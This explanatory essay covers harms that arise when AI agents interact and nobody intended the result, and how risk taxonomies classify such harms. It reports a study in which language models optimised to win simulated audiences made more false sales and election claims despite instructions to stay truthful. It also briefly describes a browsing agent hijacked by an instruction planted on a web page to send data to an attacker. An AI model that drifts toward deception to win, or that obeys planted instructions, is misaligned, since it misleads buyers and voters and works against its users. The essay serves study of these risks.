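# Harms from interacting agents that no one intended: where the split between malicious and accidental fails

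## What is a harm that no one intended?

An emergent multi-agent harm is one that results from the interaction of two or more people, organisations or AI systems, and that no person or organisation involved intended. In a minor example from April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence, and the more expensive copy reached a price of $23,698,655.93.

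The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, tells how his lab went looking for a spare copy, found both listings above a million dollars, and kept watching. Once a day the seller profnath reset its price to 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Both firms were evidently leaving the job to software. One full round therefore multiplied each price by

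0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

a rise of about 27%. A price that starts at *p* stands at *p* × 1.268ⁿ after *n* rounds, and it has doubled once 1.268ⁿ = 2, which gives *n* = ln 2 / ln 1.268 ≈ 2.9. At one round a day, the price doubled roughly every three days. The dearer copy cost about $2.2 million when Eisen's lab first saw it, and ten more rounds account for the peak.

The price peaked on 18 April, when profnath noticed it, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), a blog about academic publishing. By the next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, still 1.27 times as much. Climbing from that level to the peak at the earlier pace would take about seven weeks, so presumably neither firm had looked at the listing for some time.

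Eisen could only guess at the sellers' motives. Profnath probably wanted to be the cheapest seller by a few cents. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its strong customer ratings to attract an order, after which it would buy a copy elsewhere and keep the difference. If so, the 27% was its margin. Both are sensible ways to sell a book, and both programs worked as written. Neither owner can have wanted a price at which nobody would buy. The harm was slight, since fifteen used copies were on sale from $35.54, so the case shows the mechanism clearly but not how serious such harms can be.

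### What "intended" refers to

Whether the sellers intended what happened depends on whether we mean the act, its immediate effect, the combined outcome or the harm. Each seller intended the act, which was to run a program with a particular pricing rule. Each also intended the immediate effect, which was a price slightly below the rival's for one seller and well above it for the other. No one intended the combined outcome, in which both prices rose by a quarter every day, or the harm: a buyer could not get a new copy at a reasonable price, and neither firm could sell one.

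Intent about the act, the combined outcome and the harm are easy to confuse. An investigator who finds that bordeebook deliberately chose the figure 1.270589 has shown that it intended the act, but not yet that it intended a price in the millions. People can also intend the combined outcome without intending the harm. Neighbours who pool their fireworks for one enormous display intend the display, but if the smoke puts an asthmatic child in hospital, they did not intend that. Sometimes, though, the outcome and the harm are the same fact described in two ways. Sellers who agree to double their prices can hardly claim that they intended the revenue but not the buyers' loss.

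Criminal lawyers take similar care. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that American legislatures can adopt for their criminal statutes, the prosecution has to establish a state of mind separately for the nature of the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result. A person causes a result "with intent" under the Code only if causing it is that person's "conscious object". In what follows, intent likewise means acting in order to bring an outcome about, and foreseeing the outcome is not enough.

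Because intent is defined so narrowly, "unintended" covers much more than "unforeseen". A doctor who prescribes a drug known to cause nausea does not intend the nausea, but she expects it and has weighed it against the cure. A harm can also be unforeseen but foreseeable, and the fly book looks like a case of this. Neither firm knew the other's multiplier. But slightly undercutting a rival is about the most ordinary strategy there is, and a firm that automatically marks up from the cheapest offer might have asked what would happen if that offer were also set automatically. Eisen remarked that neither program had a built-in sanity check, and a price ceiling of a thousand dollars would have been enough.

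Someone can still be to blame for a harm that no one intended. The law grades blame on a scale, here called the fault ladder, and intent is only the top rung. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks the Model Penal Code's four states of mind from most to least culpable. In all the examples below, a woman lights a bonfire in her garden and covers her neighbour's washing in soot.

| Rung | State of mind about the result | The bonfire |
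|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | She lights the fire because she wants soot on his sheets |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | She only wants to be rid of her leaves, but she can see the sheets hanging just downwind |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The wind keeps shifting; she knows it may blow his way and takes the chance |
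| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | She never thinks to look over the fence |

The Code adds that recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Below all the levels of fault is bad luck, where she checked that the air was still but a freak gust carried the soot anyway. The soot is unintended in every version except the first.

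The ladder grades one person's state of mind about one result, so a court facing many contributors has to apply it to each of them separately. Suppose a skipper in an overfished sea is certain that the stock will collapse. To be on the second rung, knowledge, he must be practically certain that *his* conduct will cause the collapse, and he may honestly say that his one boat makes no difference. Every skipper in the fleet can say the same, so the court may find none of them on the second rung, let alone the first, even though they all saw the collapse coming.

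### What "emergent" means

Philosophers use "emergent" in a strong and a weak sense, and only the weak one matters here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains that, on the strong view, a whole has fundamentally new causal powers that its parts lack. On the weak view, the parts and their arrangement settle everything about the whole, but the whole still has features of its own worth describing. For pricing programs, we need only a more modest idea from the same literature, that some properties belong to the interaction of the parts and no part has them alone. The weight of a wall is not such a property, because it is the sum of the weights of the bricks, whatever their order.

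The growth of the fly book's price is a harm that no one intended. Against a human seller who holds her price at $40, profnath's rule would set a price of $39.93 and bordeebook's would set $50.82, and neither price would move after that. If two sellers both used profnath's rule, their prices would fall by about a third of a percent a round. Bordeebook's rule would have started a climb with any automatic rival that undercut it by less than about 21%, since prices spiral upward whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1. Whether a rule is harmless therefore depends on the rule it is paired with, and can't be determined by inspecting it alone.

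Anyone with both numbers could have predicted the whole episode with simple arithmetic, so "emergent" in this sense does not mean unpredictable. Nor does it mean that a new mind has appeared. The practical difficulty was that nobody had both numbers, or the authority to change both rules.

The same difficulty now worries people who work on AI agents, software that chooses actions to carry out a task. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists some multi-agent risks that are absent when the agents operate individually, including harmful system-level behaviour that no agent was designed to produce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), warns that as firms' agents begin to deal with other firms' agents, failures can arise between them that no single organisation's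 controls can address.

### Misuse, accident and what falls between

Sorting AI risks by intent owes much to two papers, each meant to cover only one side of that division. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The paper sorts such failures by where the design process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, may know the right one but find it impractical to consult often, or may have a correct objective but a system that learned from too little or poor data. In each case, one designer has a task in mind and one system does something else. Other agents appear mainly as parties whose interests the robot should not damage.

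In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered only scenarios in which someone deploys or compromises an AI system with the aim of undermining somebody else's security. They explicitly excluded threats that arise when actors who mean no harm respond to one another. For example, rival groups might each cut back on safety to keep up, or very fast autonomous weapons might make a conflict escalate uncontrollably. They called these threats real, important and urgent, but left them for others to study.

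In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become the prevailing approach, and objected that some risks fit neither category. They argued that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. The remedies are then to change the malicious person's motives or access, or to make the engineer more careful. But in many situations, they argued, changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk much the same. Similarly, with an avalanche it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

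Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation. On one prominent reading, this helped cause and widen a war that came largely from defensive moves and uncertainty. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. Their AI example is nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might doubt that it could still retaliate after an attack, and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

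They called this a structural perspective. "Structural risk" has since come to mean risk that arises from how actors, incentives and technologies fit together, rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. Later classifications often make it a third category, alongside malice and accident, though the two-way split by intent is still in use.

Their most concrete case supports a weaker claim than the railway example does. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. These incentives clearly help explain the death. But a single decision to leave the brake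 on would have prevented it, and the people who switched it off could hardly have been unaware of the danger. On the fault ladder, this looks more like recklessness than a harm with no one to blame.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, seems to draw the right lesson, which is that structure is primarily a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, and was never meant as a separate third category. A commenter on the post matched the AI terms to legal ones. Misuse corresponds roughly to intent, and an accident proper is something nobody could have been expected to know about. Side effects known in advance, risks knowingly taken and risks carelessly missed fall between the two, and the two-way split has no terms for them.

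The fly book shows that emergent multi-agent harm and structural risk are different ideas. Either seller could have stopped that price spiral by capping its price, so the spiral isn't structural under any test that requires that changing one participant make no difference. The wider risk of such spirals is different, because a cap on one seller's program would have done nothing about the rest of the marketplace, where Eisen thought there must be others.

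### Which cases count

Emergent multi-agent harm requires at least two agents whose interaction causes the harm. The agents may be people, organisations or software. An AI agent acts on behalf of somebody, whom *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls its principal. Only the intentions of the people and organisations involved count under the definition.

Harm caused by a single faulty system falls outside this category. The cleaning robot case is an ordinary accident, and so is a pricing program misplacing a decimal point, however many customers it affects. Hammond and colleagues similarly set aside any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with only one AI system. Here, "accident" has the narrow meaning of a system failing or behaving in a way its makers and users did not want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental"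 more broadly, for any unintended harm, whether or not a component malfunctions. The fly book case is an accident by that definition, but calling it one doesn't tell us whether there is a fault to repair.

A harm that someone secretly planned also falls outside the definition. Eisen and his friends noticed that they could predict the sellers' prices to the fifth significant digit, and they began to think about ways of exploiting it. If someone had engineered the climb to profit from it, the case would be misuse, even if neither bookseller knew. The test therefore has to cover the intentions of everyone who took part. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts the harms that AI agents cause by whether the operator was benign or malicious, so it classifies as "unintentional" a case where a browsing agent meets an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. Because the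 attacker intended the harm, this is not an emergent multi-agent harm. A participant's bad motives don't exclude a case if they concern something else. For example, a trader might set out to cheat a rival of a few dollars and place orders that help start a market-wide collapse, without intending the collapse.

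## How can parts that each work as intended cause harm together?

The booksellers' prices rose because each program reacted to the other's last price, and trading programs can react to one another in the same way. But agents can also cause harm together without reacting to each other. They may overload something they share, or make the same mistake because they run on the same model. Competition may reward the careless ones, and a group may settle on a convention that none of its members chose.

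*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) states that a system's components can all behave well without the whole behaving well. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers still mostly build and test AI systems in isolation, so for each mechanism it is worth asking what a test of one agent would show.

### Thresholds

Suppose a clinic releases its available appointments online at nine each morning, and ten patients have each asked their own AI agent to book one. At nine o'clock all ten agents query the booking service, which fails when more than five users query it at once. The service goes down and nobody gets an appointment, not even a patient who telephones, because the receptionist uses the same system.

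Each agent made one prompt, polite request to a service that exists to receive such requests. The service would still have failed if any one of the ten agents had stayed away, or even any four. At least five would have had to stay away to prevent the failure. A considerate patient who called off her agent would therefore have made no difference, whereas either seller in the fly book case could have stopped the spiral alone.

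One agent's query makes a difference only if exactly five others arrive at the same moment. Suppose each agent independently queries at nine with probability *p*. The chance that exactly five of the other nine do so is

126 × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)⁴.

As the habit spreads, the service becomes nearly certain to fail, and each agent has almost no influence on whether it does. If *p* is 0.5, the service fails on 38% of mornings, and a given agent's choice changes the outcome on 25% of mornings. If *p* is 0.9, the service fails on 99.8% of mornings, and the agent's choice changes the outcome on fewer than 1%.

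A developer who tried out one of these agents on the booking service would see a sensible query and a quick answer. A test with five copies at once would also pass. The clinic could find the limit by testing its own service under load, but it doesn't control the agents. The patients who do control them don't know the limit, and nothing goes wrong below it that might warn them.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested whether capable agents would learn to take turns. Groups of three or four language-model agents repeatedly chose whether to request a unit of a resource that could supply only one or two of them. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players and saw recent demand, but could not communicate. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit when there was room or held back when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point.

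Agents that requested the resource at random, each with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, would overload it in 26% to 31% of rounds. The smaller language models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and the larger ones in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson attribute this to agents that reason alike from the same history, which tend to make the same choice at the same time. They did not fully control the comparison between large and small models, and newer models have since overtaken all of those tested. The agents were also told only to maximise their own score, not to protect the resource, but an agent booking an appointment for its principal is in roughly the same position.

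Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a similar game with seven very small models and a resource that had room for between one and six of them. Variety among the models and the ability to learn made overloads more common when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, but nearly eliminated them when there was more room. With room for only one, demand exceeded capacity 91.5% of the time. The most successful type of agent still won 84.2% of its rounds, so an owner who looked only at that agent's score would have thought it was working very well.

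Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give all the cars identical, cheap software. This seems too quick. His simplest agents did well under scarcity because he set their request rate to the capacity divided by the population, which requires knowing both numbers. Nobody in the clinic example knows both. Even if somebody did, ten agents that each tossed a fair coin to decide whether to send a request would still bring the service down on 38% of mornings.

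Agents that behave alike can also waste capacity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents received only correct evidence about their environment but still left part of a service unused. Groups completed more jobs when their members' prompts contained different numbers than when all the prompts contained the same number. Agents picked each option at nearly the same overall rates in both cases, and the gain came from how the choices were distributed within each group.

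Overloads of this kind also happen in deployed systems. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, had two serious outages in August 2026. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, both happened because demand had outgrown the capacity of critical components, and neither came from a change to the company's code or configuration. The number of changes users saved to their code had risen from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion a month by August. In its availability report for May, GitHub (2026) attributed its rapid growth in traffic largely to AI-assisted and agentic software development. According to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to 'Availability First' as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*, the company began a plan in October 2025 to expand capacity tenfold, but by February it realised that it would need thirty times the capacity.

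Presumably no user wanted to bring GitHub down, and hardly any could have prevented the outages by staying away. Still, the outages were not pure cases of the ten-agent kind. In its report for August, GitHub (2026) explains that on the 17th one component failed to scale up as traffic peaked, and a bug then made client programs repeat their requests, which slowed the recovery. Both are ordinary faults that can be fixed in ordinary ways. An outage on 26 August looks closer to the clinic's, because a burst of incoming events arrived during a daily peak and pushed a shared database "past its tipping point".

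Museums, libraries and archives have had similar trouble with bots that gather training data for AI models. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, surveyed 43 institutions. Of these, 39 had seen a recent rise in traffic and 27 blamed these bots for it. A single bot that visits once a month has no noticeable effect on a site, but thousands at once can knock it offline, and many institutions noticed the growth only when that happened. Weinberg acknowledges that institutions with a problem were probably more likely to answer the survey. Some of the swarms may also have had a single owner, since an earlier report described harvesters that each used over 200 internet addresses at once. A swarm like that differs from the ten agents because its owner could end the harm alone, even though the two may look the same to a museum.

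### Shared models

Ten landlords in a town each use a program to screen applicants, and each program wrongly rejects 5% of good tenants. If the programs' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good tenant is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the landlords all use copies of one model, which gives the same answer to the same application, the chance is 5%. Of 1,000 good tenants who apply to every landlord, the shared model would then shut out 50 on average, while independent programs would shut out almost none.

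| | Ten independent programs | Ten copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 500 | 500 |
| Tenants with at least one wrongful rejection | about 401 | 50 |
| Tenants whom six or more landlords reject | about 0.003 | 50 |
| Tenants whom all ten landlords reject | practically none | 50 |

The two towns have the same number of errors. Independent programs spread the errors across a large group of people, who are each rejected once or twice and rent somewhere else, while copies of one program concentrate them on a small group who can't rent anywhere. A landlord who tested the program before buying it would measure a 5% error rate in either town, and a full audit of one landlord's decisions would look the same too. Someone would have to compare names across landlords to tell the towns apart.

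Copies can be much better than independent programs when one mistake is enough to do the damage. If any false alarm empties the building, ten smoke detectors that err together cause less disruption than ten that err separately. Shared models are dangerous where people rely on a second chance, or where the harm begins only once many decisions go wrong together. In the table, six simultaneous errors are about 18,000 times as likely with copies as with independent programs.

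Real language models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

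Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, as one would expect. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Some of the agreement may only mean that certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, which their measure can't rule out. But two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and plausible wrong answers seem unlikely to explain that.

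A landlord who chooses a different supplier from his neighbours may therefore get less independence than he expects. Asking a second model to check the first has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

They also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ of them, about 0.3%, would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 firms had used the same model, it would have been 75%, because every firm would have interviewed the same people. Some of the 20% may have been rejected for good reason, since some résumés are a poor fit for the job.

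A second simulation, in which each firm could hire only one person, gave mixed results. Applicants who found work got jobs they preferred more, on average, when all the firms used the same model, because anyone with one good offer tended to have several to choose from. That average leaves out the applicants who weren't hired. The firms did best with the latest models, because the models' accuracy outweighed their similarity. It is therefore sensible for an employer to pick the best model available, but if every employer does so, the same applicants keep getting rejected.

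The correlations here come from real models, many of them commercial products, but the labour market was simulated. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Toups and colleagues that also found homogeneous outcomes in deployed machine-learning systems.

### Competitive pressure

Two online shops sell phone cases, and each uses an AI agent to write its sales pitches. Each shop can pay someone to check every pitch against the product description, or skip the checks and let the agent write whatever sells. The figures below, in thousands of pounds a week, are invented.

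| | Shop B checks | Shop B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop A checks** | A earns 10, B earns 10; buyers lose 0 | A earns 6, B earns 13; buyers lose 8 |
| **Shop A skips** | A earns 13, B earns 6; buyers lose 8 | A earns 8, B earns 8; buyers lose 16 |

Shop A earns more by skipping the checks, whatever shop B does. It earns 13 instead of 10 if B checks, and 8 instead of 6 if B skips. The same is true for shop B. If each follows its own interest, both skip and earn 8 instead of 10, and the buyers lose 16. For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both would welcome a rule that forced them to check. But if they earned 11 each when both skipped, neither would want the rule, although the buyers would still lose 16.

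Both shops want to save money and sell phone cases, and neither is trying to deceive anybody. But a manager who knows that some unchecked pitches will be false is still at fault, through recklessness or perhaps knowledge, even under pressure from a rival. He also has more influence than the patient who calls off her agent, because the buyers' losses fall by half if shop A alone goes back to checking. However, this costs shop A 2 a week, and its rival gains 5.

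In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what such pressure does to a language model. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another language model simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between them, and El and Zou trained the writing model on the winner. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version. Finally, they used a separate model to check the outputs for false or harmful content.

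These are the results for text feedback. Each win rate comes from contests between a trained model and its untrained original, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Outputs flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.70% to 7.23% |
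| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.66% to 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.78% to 5.53% |

Some of the falsehoods were ordinary. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it put the death toll at 80 where the news article had "at least 78". The models did this despite explicit instructions to stay truthful.

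Some of the increases are large in relative terms, such as the near tripling of disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, but most are small in absolute terms. Llama's sales training, for example, added about three misleading pitches per thousand. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Winning and lying are also less closely linked than the paper's title implies. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40% while its sales hardly improved, and Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation.

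El and Zou checked one of the gains with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The training therefore made the text more persuasive, at least for products like phone cases. However, both versions in each training contest came from the same model, so the experiment shows the effect of an audience that selects for winning text, but not how rival firms respond to each other. Taken alone, the result could be seen as the kind of accident Amodei and colleagues described, in which a designer writes down the wrong objective. Something like the payoff table is needed to explain why a firm that noticed the problem might keep the objective anyway.

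A test of one agent could catch this harm, unlike the harm in the booking service. El and Zou caught it by examining one model's outputs at a time. But if a shop tested its agent before launch and then tuned it every week on whatever had sold best, it would be relying on a test of a model it no longer used.

Telling the agents to behave better may not be enough. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which agents competed for customers or cheap computing time. Warnings and instructions to act fairly often failed to prevent exploitative strategies while the rules of the simulation still rewarded them. Competition has certainly made people less careful outside the laboratory, as with the disabled brake in Uber's self-driving car, but people made that decision. The evidence that competition can push a language model towards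 deception comes from experiments with simulated customers, voters and readers.

### Group conventions

When a landlord lets a flat, either the landlord or the tenant has to pay for the inventory. Suppose that AI agents negotiate most lettings in a city, and that a deal falls through if the two sides' agents expect different people to pay. The agents will probably settle on one answer, since any agent that differs keeps losing deals. The city as a whole might therefore end up charging tenants, even if each agent was even-handed when its developer tested it.

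*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) suggests that interacting agents can reach a general consensus even when nothing rewards them for it. The experiments used a standard exercise called the naming game. In each population, 24 copies of one language model met in random pairs, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the two letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five encounters but no information that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using a single letter by about the fifteenth round. The fourth model got there more slowly.

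Some letters won far more often than others, although they were interchangeable and should have won about equally often. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. When asked to choose 10,000 times, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Yet populations of the same model favoured M.

The bias appeared at the third encounter. An agent that had just matched its partner almost always kept its letter, and one that had failed almost always switched. This pattern favored neither letter, and after one encounter the choices were still balanced. But an agent that had failed twice, first by playing M against Q and then by playing Q against M, went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had failed in the reverse order went back to Q only 45% of the time. Across all the likely histories, agents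 now chose M 56% of the time, and because agents copy what succeeds, this small lead grew until everyone used M.

"Group bias without individual bias" needs qualifying, because each agent did have a leaning. It showed only in how the agent responded to a history of mixed results, which an agent doesn't have until it has met others. The natural way to check a single agent for bias is to test it with an empty memory, and that would miss the leaning. Testing the agent with invented histories would reveal it, if someone thought of the right ones. Finding them is easy enough when there are only two letters and two past encounters, but much harder for letting agents with years of correspondence.

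Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn an established convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed varied widely. In one Llama 3 population, 2% was enough, or one agent in a group of 48. With Llama 2, it could take a majority of 67%. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any push. Similar experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%.

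In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the agents invented anything. The naming game is well known, and they argue that the results would look the same if the models had met the game in their training data and were reproducing its usual outcome. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) counters that the strength and direction of the group bias differ from model to model, and that the bias depends on the interaction. Barrie and Törnberg's objection seems stronger against the consensus than against the bias, because knowing how the game usually ends wouldn't lead an agent to prefer M. It leaves open whether agents would converge as readily in a situation that looked nothing like a textbook exercise.

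Later work has extended the experiment. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports tipping points in populations of 100 to 10,000 agents, using colours, shapes and names of emotions instead of letters. As the populations grew, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention approached a stable value, so the effect is not limited to small groups. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) varied which agents could interact and placed the committed agents among the best-connected or the worst-connected. Random pairing was one of the less realistic features of the original design, because some agents in real markets do far more business than others.

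Groups of agents can converge on bad decisions as well as on harmless choices of letters or colours. When Huang and colleagues had agents discuss a question over several rounds, the majority tended to prevail over a better-informed minority, even if the moderator had initially opposed the majority's view. This study and all the naming games were simulations, and the harm to the city's tenants remains hypothetical.

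Researchers planted the committed minorities in these experiments. If a landlords' association planted such agents in the lettings market to shift the cost onto tenants, that would be misuse. But agents can also stick to one behaviour without anyone planning it. If one large firm forgot to update its software, and the old version always billed the tenant, it would push the market in the same direction.

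## Where do AI risk classifications put these harms?

Suppose the clinic whose booking service went down when ten AI agents queried it at once wants to report the incident. The type of harm it should enter on the form depends on which classification the form uses. Many classifications sort harms by whether anyone intended them. Some have a separate category for harms that arise from interactions between actors, and a few hardly use intent at all.

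The outage is a hard case for most of them, because nobody intended it and no agent malfunctioned.

### Schemes that sort by intent

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks extracted from 74 earlier documents and codes most of them by cause: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each question also has the answer "other", mainly for risks whose source left the answer unclear.

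Under this scheme, the outage is classified as unintentional, caused by AI systems, and occurring after deployment. That combination accounts for 14% of all the risks, second only to intentional human acts after deployment, at 18%. More than half of the entries on discrimination and on false information are also classified as unintentional and caused by an AI system. Nothing in the classification would indicate that the outage involved several agents, or that each was harmless alone. Classifying the cause as "other" wouldn't help, because that category is for humans and AI systems interacting, or for an unclear cause.

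"Intentional" also has an unusual meaning here. Slattery and colleagues apply it to any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "unintentional" to any unexpected one. By this definition, a doctor who expects her prescription to cause nausea causes it intentionally, even though she would rather it didn't. On the fault ladder, knowledge therefore counts as intentional along with purpose. This means the outage could move from unintentional to intentional just by recurring. The first crash surprises everyone. By the third Monday, the patients have all heard about the problem and expect another crash, but they send their agents anyway because they have no better way to get an appointment. That crash counts as intentional even though the patients still don't want it.

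An early draft of the scheme had a more suitable label, "environmental". Slattery and colleagues started from a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which danger could come from the environment as well as from purpose or mistake. They made "environmental" one of the answers about intent, for risks that occur "without an intentional actor", such as unexpected effects of complexity. The coders then noticed that they used it only when there was no actor, and that "unintentional" would always have worked instead. They moved the label to the question about causes, then dropped it when they cut every question to three answers. The move made sense, because who caused a harm and whether they meant it are separate questions. But the final version has no way to record that a harm came from a situation rather than from one party.

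The coding does show where intent is an informative question. Some rows below do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Type of risk | Intentional | Unintentional | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coded risks | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 82% | 1% | 17% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Competitive dynamics | 40% | 45% | 15% |
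| Multi-agent risks | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 35% | 33% | 31% |

One can guess how a source will describe the intent behind a risk that involves fraud, but not behind one that involves the concentration of power. A likely reason is that some authors consider whether the action was intended, while others consider whether its result was. A company that buys every AI chip it can get intends to outgrow its rivals, but it may have no view on whether a handful of firms should dominate the economy.

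These percentages reflect how people write about risks, not how often anyone intends them. A single reviewer coded each risk as its source presented it, trying not to infer intent, and nobody has tested whether outside coders would agree. The figure of 28% for multi-agent risks coded as intentional should be read with particular care, because most of those risks (23% of all multi-agent risks) had an AI system as the cause. If two firms' agents each learned to hoard cheap computing time, a coder might well call the resulting shortage intentional, although it is an emergent multi-agent harm if neither firm wanted it.

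Slattery and colleagues also classify the risks by type of harm, and the outage clearly fits one of their 24 subdomains, "Multi-agent risks", whose description includes cascading failures. Only five of the 74 documents (7%) contain a risk of this type, and one of those, the paper by Hammond and colleagues, is entirely about such risks. The subdomain is under the heading "AI system safety, failures & limitations", although none of the agents at the clinic failed.

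*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) bases its categories on real events instead of published frameworks. Hoffmann, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, drew on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, then checked her categories against a random sample of 200. She found six mechanisms of harm. The three intentional ones are systems designed to do harm, misuse of systems designed for something else, and attacks on AI systems. The three unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", a consequence of deploying a system in a particular context.

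The outage is an integration harm more or less by elimination, because no agent made an error and closer supervision of any one of them would have revealed nothing wrong. But "context" suggests surroundings that someone could examine before deployment, such as a school or a hospital ward. At the clinic, the relevant context was the nine other agents, and some of their owners may not have installed them yet when the first patient tried hers.

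Hoffmann also requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. The ten agents together clearly have one, but it is less clear that any single agent does, since the service would have crashed even without that agent. Whoever records the incident therefore has to treat the ten as one system or list them all. Harms from shared models may never be recorded. When ten landlords' copies of one program wrongly reject the same tenant, each landlord sees one ordinary rejection, and there is no event for a journalist to report. Hoffmann acknowledges that the database probably under-represents less spectacular mechanisms, such as integration harm, because it depends on journalism. Hoffmann also acknowledges that some harms never appear as separate incidents.

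She regards intent as a spectrum but divides it in two to help identify whose behaviour a remedy has to change. Many incidents lie in between, where a company was negligent or even recklessly disregarded an easily foreseen harm. Outsiders rarely know how the company made its decision, so she counts borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent.

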